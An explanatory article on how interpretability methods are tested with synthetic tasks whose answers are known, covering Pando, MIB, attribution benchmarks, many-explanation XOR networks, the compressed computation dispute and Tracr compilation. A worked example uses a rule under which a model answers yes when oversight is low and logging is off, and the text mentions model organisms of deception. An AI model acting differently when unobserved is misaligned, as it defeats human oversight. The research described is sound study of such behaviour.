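# Synthetic tasks with known answers for testing interpretability methods

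## What these tests are for and the terms they use

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs. An interpretability method, or tool, takes a trained network and produces a report on it, such as which words of the input determined the answer, what a group of internal numbers represents, or which parts of the network compute the answer. Nobody has a correct report to compare this with for an ordinary network, because training, rather than an engineer, sets the network's millions or billions of numbers, and no written account of the resulting calculation exists. Researchers therefore build synthetic tasks, artificial problems for which they know at least part of the correct answer in advance, and try their tools on networks that solve them. The known answer is called the ground truth.

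In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) say they built networks that run known programs partly because it is unclear whether an interpretation has succeeded when the program inside a network is unknown. Plausibility is a weak substitute for a known answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that the inputs that most strongly activate part of a network often suggest a plausible meaning even for a part picked arbitrarily. Fidelity, the degree to which an explanation reproduces the network's output, is also a weak substitute. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, object that two explanations can reproduce the output about equally well and still disagree about why the network gave it. They compare this to grading an algorithm that sorts data into groups when nobody knows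 the right groups.

### From a rule to a score

Most synthetic tests follow the same steps, which a small rule can illustrate. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained language models to answer yes or no to a record of ten named fields. In one scenario, the record describes a request to an AI system, with fields such as oversight level, logging, tool access, user trust score and risk estimate. Suppose the rule is to answer yes exactly when oversight is low, logging is off and the risk estimate is above 70, so the other seven fields make no difference.

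The builder first chooses this generating rule. Zhong and colleagues draw theirs at random, as decision trees (branching sequences of questions about the fields) that use one to four of the ten fields. The builder can then put the rule into data by generating many records and labelling each one by the rule; *Pando* uses 100,000 records per model. Another option is to put the rule into a network's weights (its adjustable numbers), for example by calculating them directly from a written program, which gives a compiled transformer. Some tests use no network and plant known features in artificial activations.

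When a rule is contained in data, researchers next train a model on that data. *Pando* finetunes Gemma 2, an existing language model with about two billion weights, by continuing its training on the labelled records. The researchers keep a model only if it agrees with the rule on more than 95% of validation records, so that a tool is not penalised for missing a rule the model never learned. A language model deliberately trained to have a known behaviour is called a model organism, a term borrowed from biology, where it refers to species such as fruit flies and mice. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes model organisms as simplified stand-ins for undesired behaviours, such as deception, that can arise in language models without anyone planting them.

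The tester then runs the tool on the finished network and scores its report. In the example, one natural way to do this is to compare the reported fields with the three in the rule. Precision is the share of reported fields that belong to the rule, recall is the share of the rule's fields that the report contains, and the F1 score is their harmonic mean. A report of oversight, logging and user trust has precision and recall of 2/3, so its F1 is also 2/3. A report listing all ten fields has perfect recall, but its precision falls to 3/10 and its F1 to about 0.46.

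The other natural score is how well the network's answers can be predicted. *Pando* reveals the network's answers on ten records and tests predictions of its answers on ninety more. The two scores can differ. A report with the right three fields but a risk threshold of 40 has a perfect F1, yet it gives the wrong answer for every record with low oversight, logging off and a risk estimate above 40 but no higher than 70. The prediction score also depends on more than the tool, because one language model turns the tool's output into a rule in words and another applies that rule to the ninety records. Zhong and colleagues therefore keep both language models fixed and vary only the tool.

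### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token position. This running list is the residual stream. A stack of layers revises it, and each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the list at each position separately. Both blocks add to the stream and leave what was there in place:

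stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The final stream is the sum of the input's initial values and what each block added, so a researcher can examine what a single block contributed. An attention block contains several attention heads working in parallel. At each position, a head assigns weights to the positions available to it and brings over a weighted mixture of their contents. In the example, one head might carry "off" from the logging field to the last position, where the network produces its yes or no.

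The weights stay the same from one input to the next once training has ended. The numbers that the network computes for a particular input are its activations, and most tools work on these. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "logging is off", and researchers usually model it as a direction in the space of activations. On this view an activation list h is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

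h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …,

where each a is the strength of one feature on the current input.

A list of two numbers has room for only two directions at right angles. Three directions can fit if they are 120 degrees apart, but then a value along one also shows up partly along the other two. Superposition is the same arrangement on a large scale, with more features than dimensions, stored along directions that overlap slightly. It works tolerably well when few features are active at once, and it would explain why a single neuron (one entry in the list) often responds to several unrelated things. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

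### What the tools report

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition. It is a small second network. Its encoder turns an activation list h into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from z by adding up the matching entries of a learned dictionary of directions. In its standard form, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how strongly. A low value shows that the dictionary represents the activations compactly. It doesn't show that the dictionary's entries are the features the network uses, because the formula doesn't include those features.

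To build a probe, the researcher starts by picking a property, then labels inputs with it and trains a small classifier to predict it from the network's activations. Success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. For example, user trust might be perfectly readable from the activations of a network that ignores it when answering.

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to one output. (Here "feature" means an input field or a pixel, an older usage that survives in the name.) Some methods follow gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input value changes. Others alter a part of the input and record the difference,

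score of a part = f(input) − f(input with that part altered),

where f is the network's output.

A transformer is a graph in which each component, such as a head or an MLP, feeds its output to later components. A circuit is the subset of components and connections that carries out a given behaviour, and circuit tools are used to find it. Researchers do this by changing activations while the network runs. Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, an average or some other uninformative value. Activation patching usually replaces it with the activation the component had on another input, which is also called an interchange intervention. Suppose the network answers yes to one record, and a second record differs only in having logging on. If copying one head's activation from the second run into the first changes the answer to no, that head carries information about logging that the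 network uses.

The usual grade for a circuit is faithfulness, the extent to which the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define it as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m measures the behaviour, typically as the gap between the network's scores for two competing answers. N is the full network, C is the network with everything outside the circuit ablated or patched, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated or patched. If the gaps for N, C and ∅ are 5, 4 and 1, faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 3/4. Faithfulness also depends on which values replace those of the ablated or patched components. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that changing this choice alone can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

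All of these methods need white-box access (access to the model's weights and activations), except for some attribution methods. An evaluator with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, but a patient one can often work out a rule from those alone. *Pando* therefore gives every method it compares the same ten records with answers, so that a white-box tool gets credit only for what it adds to them.

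### Task, features and mechanism

"Knowing the answer" can mean knowing the input-output rule (ground truth about the task), the variables that the network represents (ground truth about the features), or the components that compute those variables (ground truth about the mechanism).

The division resembles one that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for brains, which has three levels: the problem a system solves, the representations and procedure it uses to solve it, and the physical parts that implement them. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply these levels to language models in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) illustrates them with grammar. The claim that a model completes sentences grammatically is about the problem. The claim that it finds the subject, determines whether it is singular or plural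 and chooses the verb to match is about the procedure. The claim that a certain set of neurons encodes the subject's number is about the parts. The levels fit synthetic tests only loosely, because Marr's middle level covers both representations and procedure, while a tester often knows the variables but not the steps that connect them.

Ground truth about the task can be used to test any tool whose report can be reduced to statements about the input or predictions of the output. Feature attribution is the obvious example, but the fields in a rule are not always the fields that mattered for a given record. For a record with high oversight, logging off and risk at 90, the answer is no, and only changing oversight would alter it. If logging is on as well, changing any one field leaves the answer at no, so the altering method gives every field a score of zero even though the rule uses three fields.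 A tester therefore has to decide whether the tool should identify the fields in the rule or the fields that mattered for the record.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the truth about the process that generated the data from the truth about the model's behaviour. The two can differ if a network has learned a shortcut, such as relying on a field that happened to accompany low oversight in the training data. An attribution tool that exposes the shortcut is right about the network but wrong by the rule used to generate the data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore calculate the correct scores from the trained network itself, by altering one part of the input at a time. This is easier to do well with synthetic data because the builder can generate the altered input properly, whereas cutting a piece out of a photograph means filling the hole with something the network may never have seen.

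Testing SAEs and probes requires ground truth about features. If the builder knows the true directions, the tester can measure the angle between each one and the nearest dictionary entry. Knowing the rule isn't enough, because a network that follows the example rule might represent "risk above 70" as a yes-or-no variable, or it might carry the raw number to the end and compare it with 70 there. An SAE that finds no direction for "risk above 70" has made a mistake only in the first case.

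Testing circuit tools requires ground truth about the mechanism. Mueller and colleagues note that if one knew the true circuit, one could compute precision and recall over its parts, as with the fields above, and would not have to rely on faithfulness. Few builders know the true circuit. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives two ways to get there, which are to compile a program into weights or to force a network during training to follow a chosen explanation. A complete account of the mechanism also gives the variables and the rule. Because different mechanisms can compute the same rule, the mechanism cannot be inferred from the rule alone, and Zhong and colleagues accordingly do not claim that their models store the rule as a tree. *Pando* includes SAEs and circuit tools, but it grades them on whether their output helps someone recover the rule, which tests usefulness more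 than correctness.

### The missing standard

In their survey, Barez and colleagues write that interpretability still lacks widely accepted standards for benchmarks and evaluation. Their proposed remedies include synthetic tasks with ground-truth circuits and toy models with known mechanisms. Part of the problem is that each family of tools has its own measure. Researchers judge SAEs by reconstruction error and sparsity, circuits by how much behaviour they recover, and steering vectors (directions added to a model's activations to shift its behaviour) by the change in behaviour, even though all three can be used to steer a model. They also criticize the use of hand-picked examples and the lack of comparisons with simple alternatives.

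*MIB* is a benchmark with one track for tools that locate circuits and another for tools that find variables. It has four tasks and public leaderboards, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition built around it. Most of the models in *MIB* are ordinary ones such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, whose true circuits nobody knows, so its main circuit scores are based on faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues also include one model that they trained to contain a known circuit, which is the only model where they can check a tool's choice of connections against the right ones.

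Barez and colleagues also leave open whether explanations of mechanism have an objective ground truth. If someone derived a network's weights from a program, that program seems to be the ground truth. But a trained network may have several descriptions, at different levels of detail, that all fit the results of every intervention anyone has tried.

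## A known task does not fix how a network solves it

A generating rule determines the correct output for every input, but not how a trained network computes it. A network can even get every training example right while ignoring some of the input features the rule depends on. This problem is easiest to see in feature attribution, where the known answer is only a list of input features and their importance.

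### Which inputs a network uses

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced XAI-BENCH, a library of synthetic datasets. The user picks a probability distribution for the input features, including how strongly they correlate, and a function that turns the features into a label. Many attribution scores depend on what a model would output on average if some features were unknown. Because the distribution is known, researchers can compute these averages exactly instead of estimating them, as they must with real data, often badly where examples are scarce.

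Exact averages give exact Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the features. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the expected output when that feature becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known. Liu and colleagues grade an attribution tool by how well its scores correlate with these values. The number of feature sets to average over doubles with each added feature, so the method is slow for inputs with many features.

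Even an exact calculation of each feature's credit requires choosing whether to account for correlation between features. Take two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and a model that outputs the first, f(x) = x₁. Suppose both features equal 1. Learning x₂ first raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, and learning it after x₁ adds nothing, so x₂ receives (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4 of the credit and x₁ receives 0.6, although the model never uses x₂. If the calculation treats the features as independent, x₁ receives all the credit. Following earlier work, Liu and colleagues call the first approach true to the data and the second true to the model. They recommend the second for explaining why a model refused someone a loan. Both calculations use the trained model's own outputs, so neither assumes that the model learned the label function.

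A network may not use every feature that was designed to determine the label. Other builders of synthetic tasks assumed that if squares and circles determine the label, a good attribution highlights the squares and circles. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) objects that a network might recognise a square by its corners alone. It cites the Rashomon effect, the existence of many equally accurate models that use different information. In its demonstration, the designed features were objects at the centre and at the edge of an image, and a network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A test that expected both to be highlighted would have penalised an attribution tool for correctly leaving the centre blank.

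Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote the weights by hand. Their main network looks at an image with patches of several colours on a plain background and names the colour that covers the most pixels. It consists of ReLU units, where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Such units can test for an exact whole number. For whole-number x,

S_i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 if it is not, so ReLU(S_{N−1}(x) − S_N(x)) is 1 only when x equals N. The network runs this test on a pixel's red, green and blue values, adds the three results, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU, which gives 1 only for the exact target colour. Later layers count the matching pixels. By design, every pixel in a coloured patch matters, and all of them matter equally.

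Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSHAP, one of the attribution methods they tested, highlighted the right pixels but gave some positive scores and others negative scores, even among neighbours of similar colour. They also added channels that respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. Altering pixels and watching the output, the usual way to check an attribution without ground truth, proved unreliable with these channels present.

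Rahnama (2023) describes the general difficulty in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. When an explanation disagrees with the truth built into the data, either the explanation is wrong or the model learned something else, and we can't tell which from the score. Rahnama prefers to test explanations on simple models whose workings can be inspected directly, such as linear ones, but acknowledges that this also has limits.

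Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) still make the old assumption in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*. They placed six kinds of geometric shape on crowded picture-book backgrounds and concluded from test accuracy of about 99% that their networks decide by the pixels of the shape. All six classes share the same backgrounds, so the backgrounds can't help tell the classes apart, and a tool that highlights the background is probably wrong. But the networks may well need only part of a shape, such as one corner of a triangle.

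Intervening on the trained network avoids the guess. FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds, lets a researcher remove a beak or a wing, fill in the background behind it and record how far the network's output falls. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures are nothing new to the network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this procedure to silhouettes, time series and tables. For tables, they lower one value by one of 100 steps. Their label is yes when

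0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6,

with each x between 0 and 1. The weights suggest a fixed order of importance, yet if x₁ is 0, the sum cannot exceed 0.375, and no change to x₂ or x₃ alone will alter the label. A poor model is no obstacle to the procedure: the time-series classifier had an F1 score of only 0.63, and its true attributions were still well defined. Measured this way, the nine attribution methods they tested showed significant limitations.

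### Many explanations of one XOR network

Changing the inputs shows what a network responds to, but says little about the steps in between. XOR (exclusive or) is about the smallest task where this matters. It is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and simpler gates can produce it in more than one way:

A: (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)

B: (x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)

| x | y | x OR y | x AND y | Result of A | x AND NOT y | y AND NOT x | Result of B |
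|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two ReLU neurons are enough for each sequence:

A: ReLU(x + y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1)

B: ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

An interchange intervention can distinguish these two networks even though they give the same answers. We run each network on x = 1, y = 0, but set its first neuron to the value it has on x = 0, y = 1. In network A, that value is 1 for both inputs, so the output stays at 1. In network B, the neuron's value changes from 1 to 0, so the output falls too.

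A single network can contain all four neurons, add the two results, and answer yes when the total exceeds 0.5. If A's neurons are deleted, B's still give all four correct answers, and vice versa. A circuit tool that reports either A or B has therefore found a perfect circuit. Both circuits have two neurons, so a preference for small circuits doesn't help choose between them.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that ordinary training produces this situation on a much larger scale. They studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example, which computes XOR perfectly, has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output.

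Méloux and colleagues searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they ran every possible sub-network on its own and kept those with no errors. Then they went through the neurons of each one, layer by layer, and listed every logic gate that fitted the activations. A neuron with the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs could be an OR gate if 1 counts as true, or an AND gate if only 2 does. They kept a reading only if it left enough information for the layers that follow. The first neuron in network A has these values, but it can't be read as AND, because both neurons would then be false on x = 0, y = 0 and on x = 1, y = 0, where the outputs have to differ. Even with this filter, they found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

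They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for groups of neurons that could stand for its intermediate gates. They accepted a match only if the network and the algorithm agreed after every interchange intervention. They tried just two algorithms on this network and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

Méloux and colleagues call this a failure of identifiability, a term from statistics for whether data can pin down a model's parameters. They trained many networks on single logic gates and found more explanations as they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. These figures exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match to an algorithm,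 and none had exactly one circuit explanation.

The counts treat the same algorithm in different neurons as different explanations, so they are not counts of distinct algorithms. However, an exhaustive search would have found more explanations, because the searches for readings considered only gates that sit in a single neuron, and the larger experiments skipped the densest circuits. Two-input gates also give a false explanation few chances to fail, since it has to match only four input combinations, apart from the noise. Networks trained on several gates at once provide some support for this. They had significantly fewer explanations per gate as the number of gates rose from one to four, but the change beyond four was not significant. A test builder could therefore try to reduce the number of explanations by training one small network on several tasks.

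Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, the only part small enough to search, contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Any valid circuit through the earlier layers could connect to any of these, so the whole network has either no perfect circuit or at least 3,209. They concede that transformers trained on text might behave differently, but they want a reason to expect the problem to go away.

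One response is to accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and helps to control it. For cases where uniqueness matters, Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard from the theory of causal abstraction, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and justify each omission. Both two-neuron circuits in the four-neuron network above would fail this standard, because deleting either pair changes the total from 2 to 1 whenever the answer is yes. The correct explanation is that the network runs both sequences side by side.

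Separately trained networks can also differ from each other, even when each is measured exactly. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state forward, to report whether the number of ones so far is odd. This task is called parity and is equivalent to applying XOR repeatedly. All 30 networks reached 100% accuracy. For every possible set of hidden units in each network, they replaced the units' values with values from a different sequence and checked whether the later output followed the replacement. With a required success rate of 90%, the smallest set that carried the running answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. So a builder who knows that the task is parity still doesn't know how large the right circuit is.

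They applied the same measurement to language models on a task that requires picking out the right person's name. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, needs three attention heads. Five models of the same design that differ only in their random seed need two, and in each of them exactly one pair of heads is enough. This is more encouraging than the XOR counts because it shows that the smallest set can be unique in a given network. However, the set only identifies which heads carry one variable and does not show how the rest of the algorithm works. Its size also depends on the required success rate. At 95%, some of the seeds need two heads and others need three. Reported circuits can also change with the sample of test inputs.

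### The dispute over compressed computation

Researchers usually test a new kind of tool first on a toy network that they believe contains what the tool should find. If they are wrong about the network, they may not notice the mistake when the tool scores well.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. The method looks for components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. It also favours simple components, which read from and write to few directions. Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy networks with what they call ground truth mechanisms. One of these networks compresses 40 features into 10 dimensions. Each active feature uses only the matching column of the weight matrix, so there is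 a good case for treating each column as a mechanism. APD's components pointed almost exactly along the columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, but were about 6% too short.

Their compressed computation network is harder to judge. It receives 100 inputs, most of them zero at any one time, and has to output x + ReLU(x) for each. A residual stream of 1,000 numbers carries each input along its own fixed random direction. The stream passes x to the output unchanged, but the network has only 50 neurons to compute 100 ReLU functions. The trained network did better than a naive solution that gives 50 inputs a neuron each and neglects the rest, and each of its neurons contributed to the outputs for many inputs. This suggested that the network contained 100 mechanisms, one per input, that shared neurons.

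APD found a component for each of the 100 inputs. When Braun and colleagues deleted half of the components at a time, the output barely changed if they kept the component for the active input, and the error rose sharply if they removed it. Some components, however, partly served a second input. The theory of computation in superposition holds that a network can compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons if its inputs are sparse. Braun and colleagues suspected that their network might not depend on sparsity in the expected way but could not confirm this, and they used the name "compressed computation" to avoid confusion.

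Their doubt was justified, according to Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, who had first set out the argument in an online post of June 2025 with the same title. The trouble starts with the random directions. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly at right angles, but they typically overlap by about 0.03. When the network reads one input back out of the stream, it therefore picks up a little of every other active input. Bhagat and colleagues collect these errors in a matrix M, so that the stream delivers x − Mx where it should deliver x. Because the target is x + ReLU(x), the 50 neurons have to supply

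ReLU(x) + Mx.

The added term was the reason for the good score. An input that the neurons do not handle adds ½∫₀¹x² dx = 1/6 to the loss on average, so the naive solution, which handles only half of the inputs, has a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083, per input. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the trained network no longer beat this figure on sparse inputs. With random matrices for M, the loss fell as the entries grew, up to a size of about 0.03. To check whether M only helped training find a better solution that would also work without it, they took a network trained with M and continued training it without M. The loss went straight back to the naive level.

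The weights also reflected M. The neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50 directions in which M is positive. Weights calculated from M alone beat the naive loss but didn't match the trained network, so part of its mechanism is still unexplained, which is why the title includes "probably".

APD may still have split this network correctly, but finding 100 components no longer confirms it, because 100 was considered the right answer only when the network was thought to compute 100 ReLU functions in superposition. The network is still used as a test. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, present targeted parameter decomposition (tPD), a method that uses less compute and looks only for the components active on chosen inputs. They report that full decomposition identifies 100 mechanisms in the compressed computation network, and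 that tPD, aimed at three of the inputs, recovers exactly three in about 500 training steps instead of 2,500. They describe this as recovering ground truth, but the 100 mechanisms themselves come from decomposition, so the result is better evidence that tPD agrees with full decomposition while using less compute.

In the closest thing to a reply from the builders, Stefan Heimersheim, who helped develop APD and also co-wrote the criticism, has since changed the toy network so that it does what its designers wanted. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the direct path for x, and M with it, and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. The choice of power determines whether neglecting some inputs lowers the total loss. Compare errors of 0 and 1 on two inputs with errors of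 0.75 on both. The squares add up to 1 and 1.125, which favours neglecting one input. The fourth powers add up to 1 and about 0.63, which favours handling both.

The new network handles all 100 inputs about equally well, and the naive solution's loss is about 28 times higher than the new network's. Each input activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve combinations. To check that the combination identifies the input, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one input onto the neurons in another input's combination. The network's largest output was then the one for the second input in every case. They also rebuilt the network from its combinations and three fitted numbers, and the rebuilt network's loss was only 13% higher than the original's.

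They plan to use this network as ground truth for parameter decomposition and other tools. The case for this is much stronger than it was for the original network, but the ground truth comes from analysing a trained network, and they say they don't fully understand its individual weights. The task also doesn't determine which combinations the network learns. When they replaced the learned combinations with suitably designed ones, the rebuilt network did about as well.

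### Two remedies

One solution is to fix the mechanism by construction. Zhang and colleagues write the weights by hand, Lindner and colleagues' Tracr compiles a program into a transformer, and strict interchange intervention training makes a network follow a chosen circuit as it learns. But such networks may be unlike the ones people want to understand. Zhang and colleagues warn that an evaluation on designed networks alone might be biased, and use theirs only as a sanity check. If a method fails on a designed network, it does not work on all networks of that kind, but passing does not prove that it works on the others.

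The alternative is to train a network normally and score only what the rule determines. If the network agrees with the rule on every possible input, the rule determines its answers and which changes to an input would alter them. A tester can grade a tool on both without knowing the steps in between, much as Zhong and colleagues do in *Pando*. The AttributionLab network that ignored the central objects showed that high accuracy on the training data does not guarantee such agreement. A builder therefore has to test the network on inputs where the rule and the likely shortcuts give different answers before treating the rule as the truth.

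## Compiling a written program into a transformer

Zhang and colleagues wrote the weights of their colour-counting network by hand. With a compiler, someone writes a short program instead, and the compiler calculates the weights of a transformer that carries out the program. This requires every instruction in the programming language to match something a transformer layer can do.

### The RASP language

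*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced such a language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). Every variable in a RASP program is a sequence with one value for each position in the input. The two built-in variables are `tokens`, the input itself, and `indices`, the position numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The programmer derives all other variables from these.

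An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there. On the input "xacx", the test `tokens == "x"` gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The compiler implements these operations with an MLP, which also processes each position separately.

A program moves information between positions with two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, which together implement an attention head. `select` compares a sequence of keys with a sequence of queries and returns a yes-or-no table. The entry in row i and column j is yes if the key at position j and the query at position i satisfy a chosen comparison, such as "equal" or "less than". `aggregate` takes this table and a sequence of values, and averages the values in each row's selected columns. To reverse a word of length n, for example, the program selects key position n − 1 − i for each query position i, then aggregates the tokens. Each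 row has only one selected column, so the average is the token at that position.

Another operation, `selector_width`, counts the selected entries in each row. If a program selects equal tokens in "hello" and counts them, the result is the number of times each letter occurs: 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

RASP has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues found that transformers trained on a task occasionally arrive at the same solution as the RASP program for it. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) has since worked in the opposite direction from compilation, going from trained transformers to programs.

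### From program to weights

Weiss and colleagues' software worked out how many layers and heads a program needs. Tracr, the compiler by Lindner and colleagues, also writes the weights. Their main example has three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

At each position, the program gives the fraction of tokens so far, including the current one, that are "x".

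Tracr first turns the program into a graph with one node for each operation. It then lists the values each variable can take. The list is finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length. With four positions, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 1.

Tracr needs the list of possible values to store a categorical variable. The variable gets one dimension of the residual stream for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the others. A numerical variable gets a single dimension, which holds the number. `frac_prevs` is numerical, so it takes one dimension, while a categorical version would take seven. Tracr's attention heads can only compare categorical variables.

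Next, Tracr translates each node separately. Elementwise operations become MLPs, which work as lookup tables for categorical variables and as piecewise linear approximations for numerical ones. Each pair of `select` and `aggregate` becomes an attention head. `selector_width` becomes an attention head and an MLP, which rely on a beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) that Tracr requires at the start of every input. The head attends equally to BOS and to the w selected tokens, and it reads the value 1 from BOS and 0 from the rest. It outputs the average, 1/(1 + w), and the MLP computes w from that.

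Tracr then assigns the translated nodes to layers so that each comes after the nodes it depends on. It uses rules of thumb that give a correct order but sometimes more layers than necessary. Each variable has its own dimensions of the residual stream in every layer, at right angles to those of every other variable. Finally, Tracr writes the weight matrices of a standard transformer without layer normalisation, a rescaling step found in most language models.

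### A worked example

The compiled model for `frac_prevs` has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input (the identity of each token, its position and a constant 1), and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The model has two layers, but the first attention block and the last MLP do nothing. They are there only because every layer must have both kinds of block.

On the input "xacx", the first MLP writes `is_x` into the stream as 1, 0, 0, 1, with 0 at BOS. The single head in the second layer does the rest of the computation. It multiplies the stream at each position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To score a pair of positions, it multiplies one's query by the other's key entry by entry and adds up the products. Softmax turns each row of scores into weights by taking the exponential of every score and dividing each result by the sum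 of the row's exponentials. The head then averages the values using these weights.

Tracr first calculates the product of the query and key matrices, then splits it into the two matrices. The split below is one of many that give the same scores. It shows only the seven stream entries that the head uses and omits a constant scaling factor. The entries p₀ to p₃ mark the position.

| Stream entry | Query matrix | Key matrix | Value matrix |
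|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| p₁ | 100, 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| p₂ | 100, 100, 100, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| p₃ | 100, 100, 100, 100, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| constant 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 50 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| BOS marker | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| is_x | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

The upper left part of the query matrix is the `select` table for "key position at most query position", multiplied by 100. At the "a", p₁ and the constant are both 1, so the query is the sum of their rows, (100, 100, 0, 0, 50). Its scores with BOS, x, a, c and x are 50, 100, 100, 0 and 0. After softmax, the first "x" and the "a" each get a weight of 1/2, and BOS gets about 10⁻²². The same calculation at each position gives the full attention pattern. The values are 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1.

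| Query position | BOS | x | a | c | x | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| x | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

BOS has a score of 50 so that it takes all the attention weight when a program selects no token. Without this score, softmax would spread the weight over tokens the program did not select.

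The factor of 100 makes attention almost all-or-nothing. When a head selects a single token, as in the program that reverses a word, that token gets practically all the weight and keeps it if the scores change slightly. A gradient-based tool would therefore assign the scores little importance even though the program depends on them, and this error would come partly from the compiler's choice of scale.

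The scores are also why Tracr accepts a slightly narrower language than RASP, which lets a programmer join two selections with "and" or "or". If each selection adds 1 to a token's score before scaling, a token that satisfies both has 2 and a token that satisfies one has 1. This works for "and", since the tokens with 2 take all the weight, but not for "or", where both kinds of token should get equal weight. Lindner and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases, no choice of query and key weights solves this when the two selections use separate variables. The programmer can instead define a combined variable with one value for every pair of values, but it is larger, since two variables with ten values each become one with a hundred.

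### Testing circuit tools

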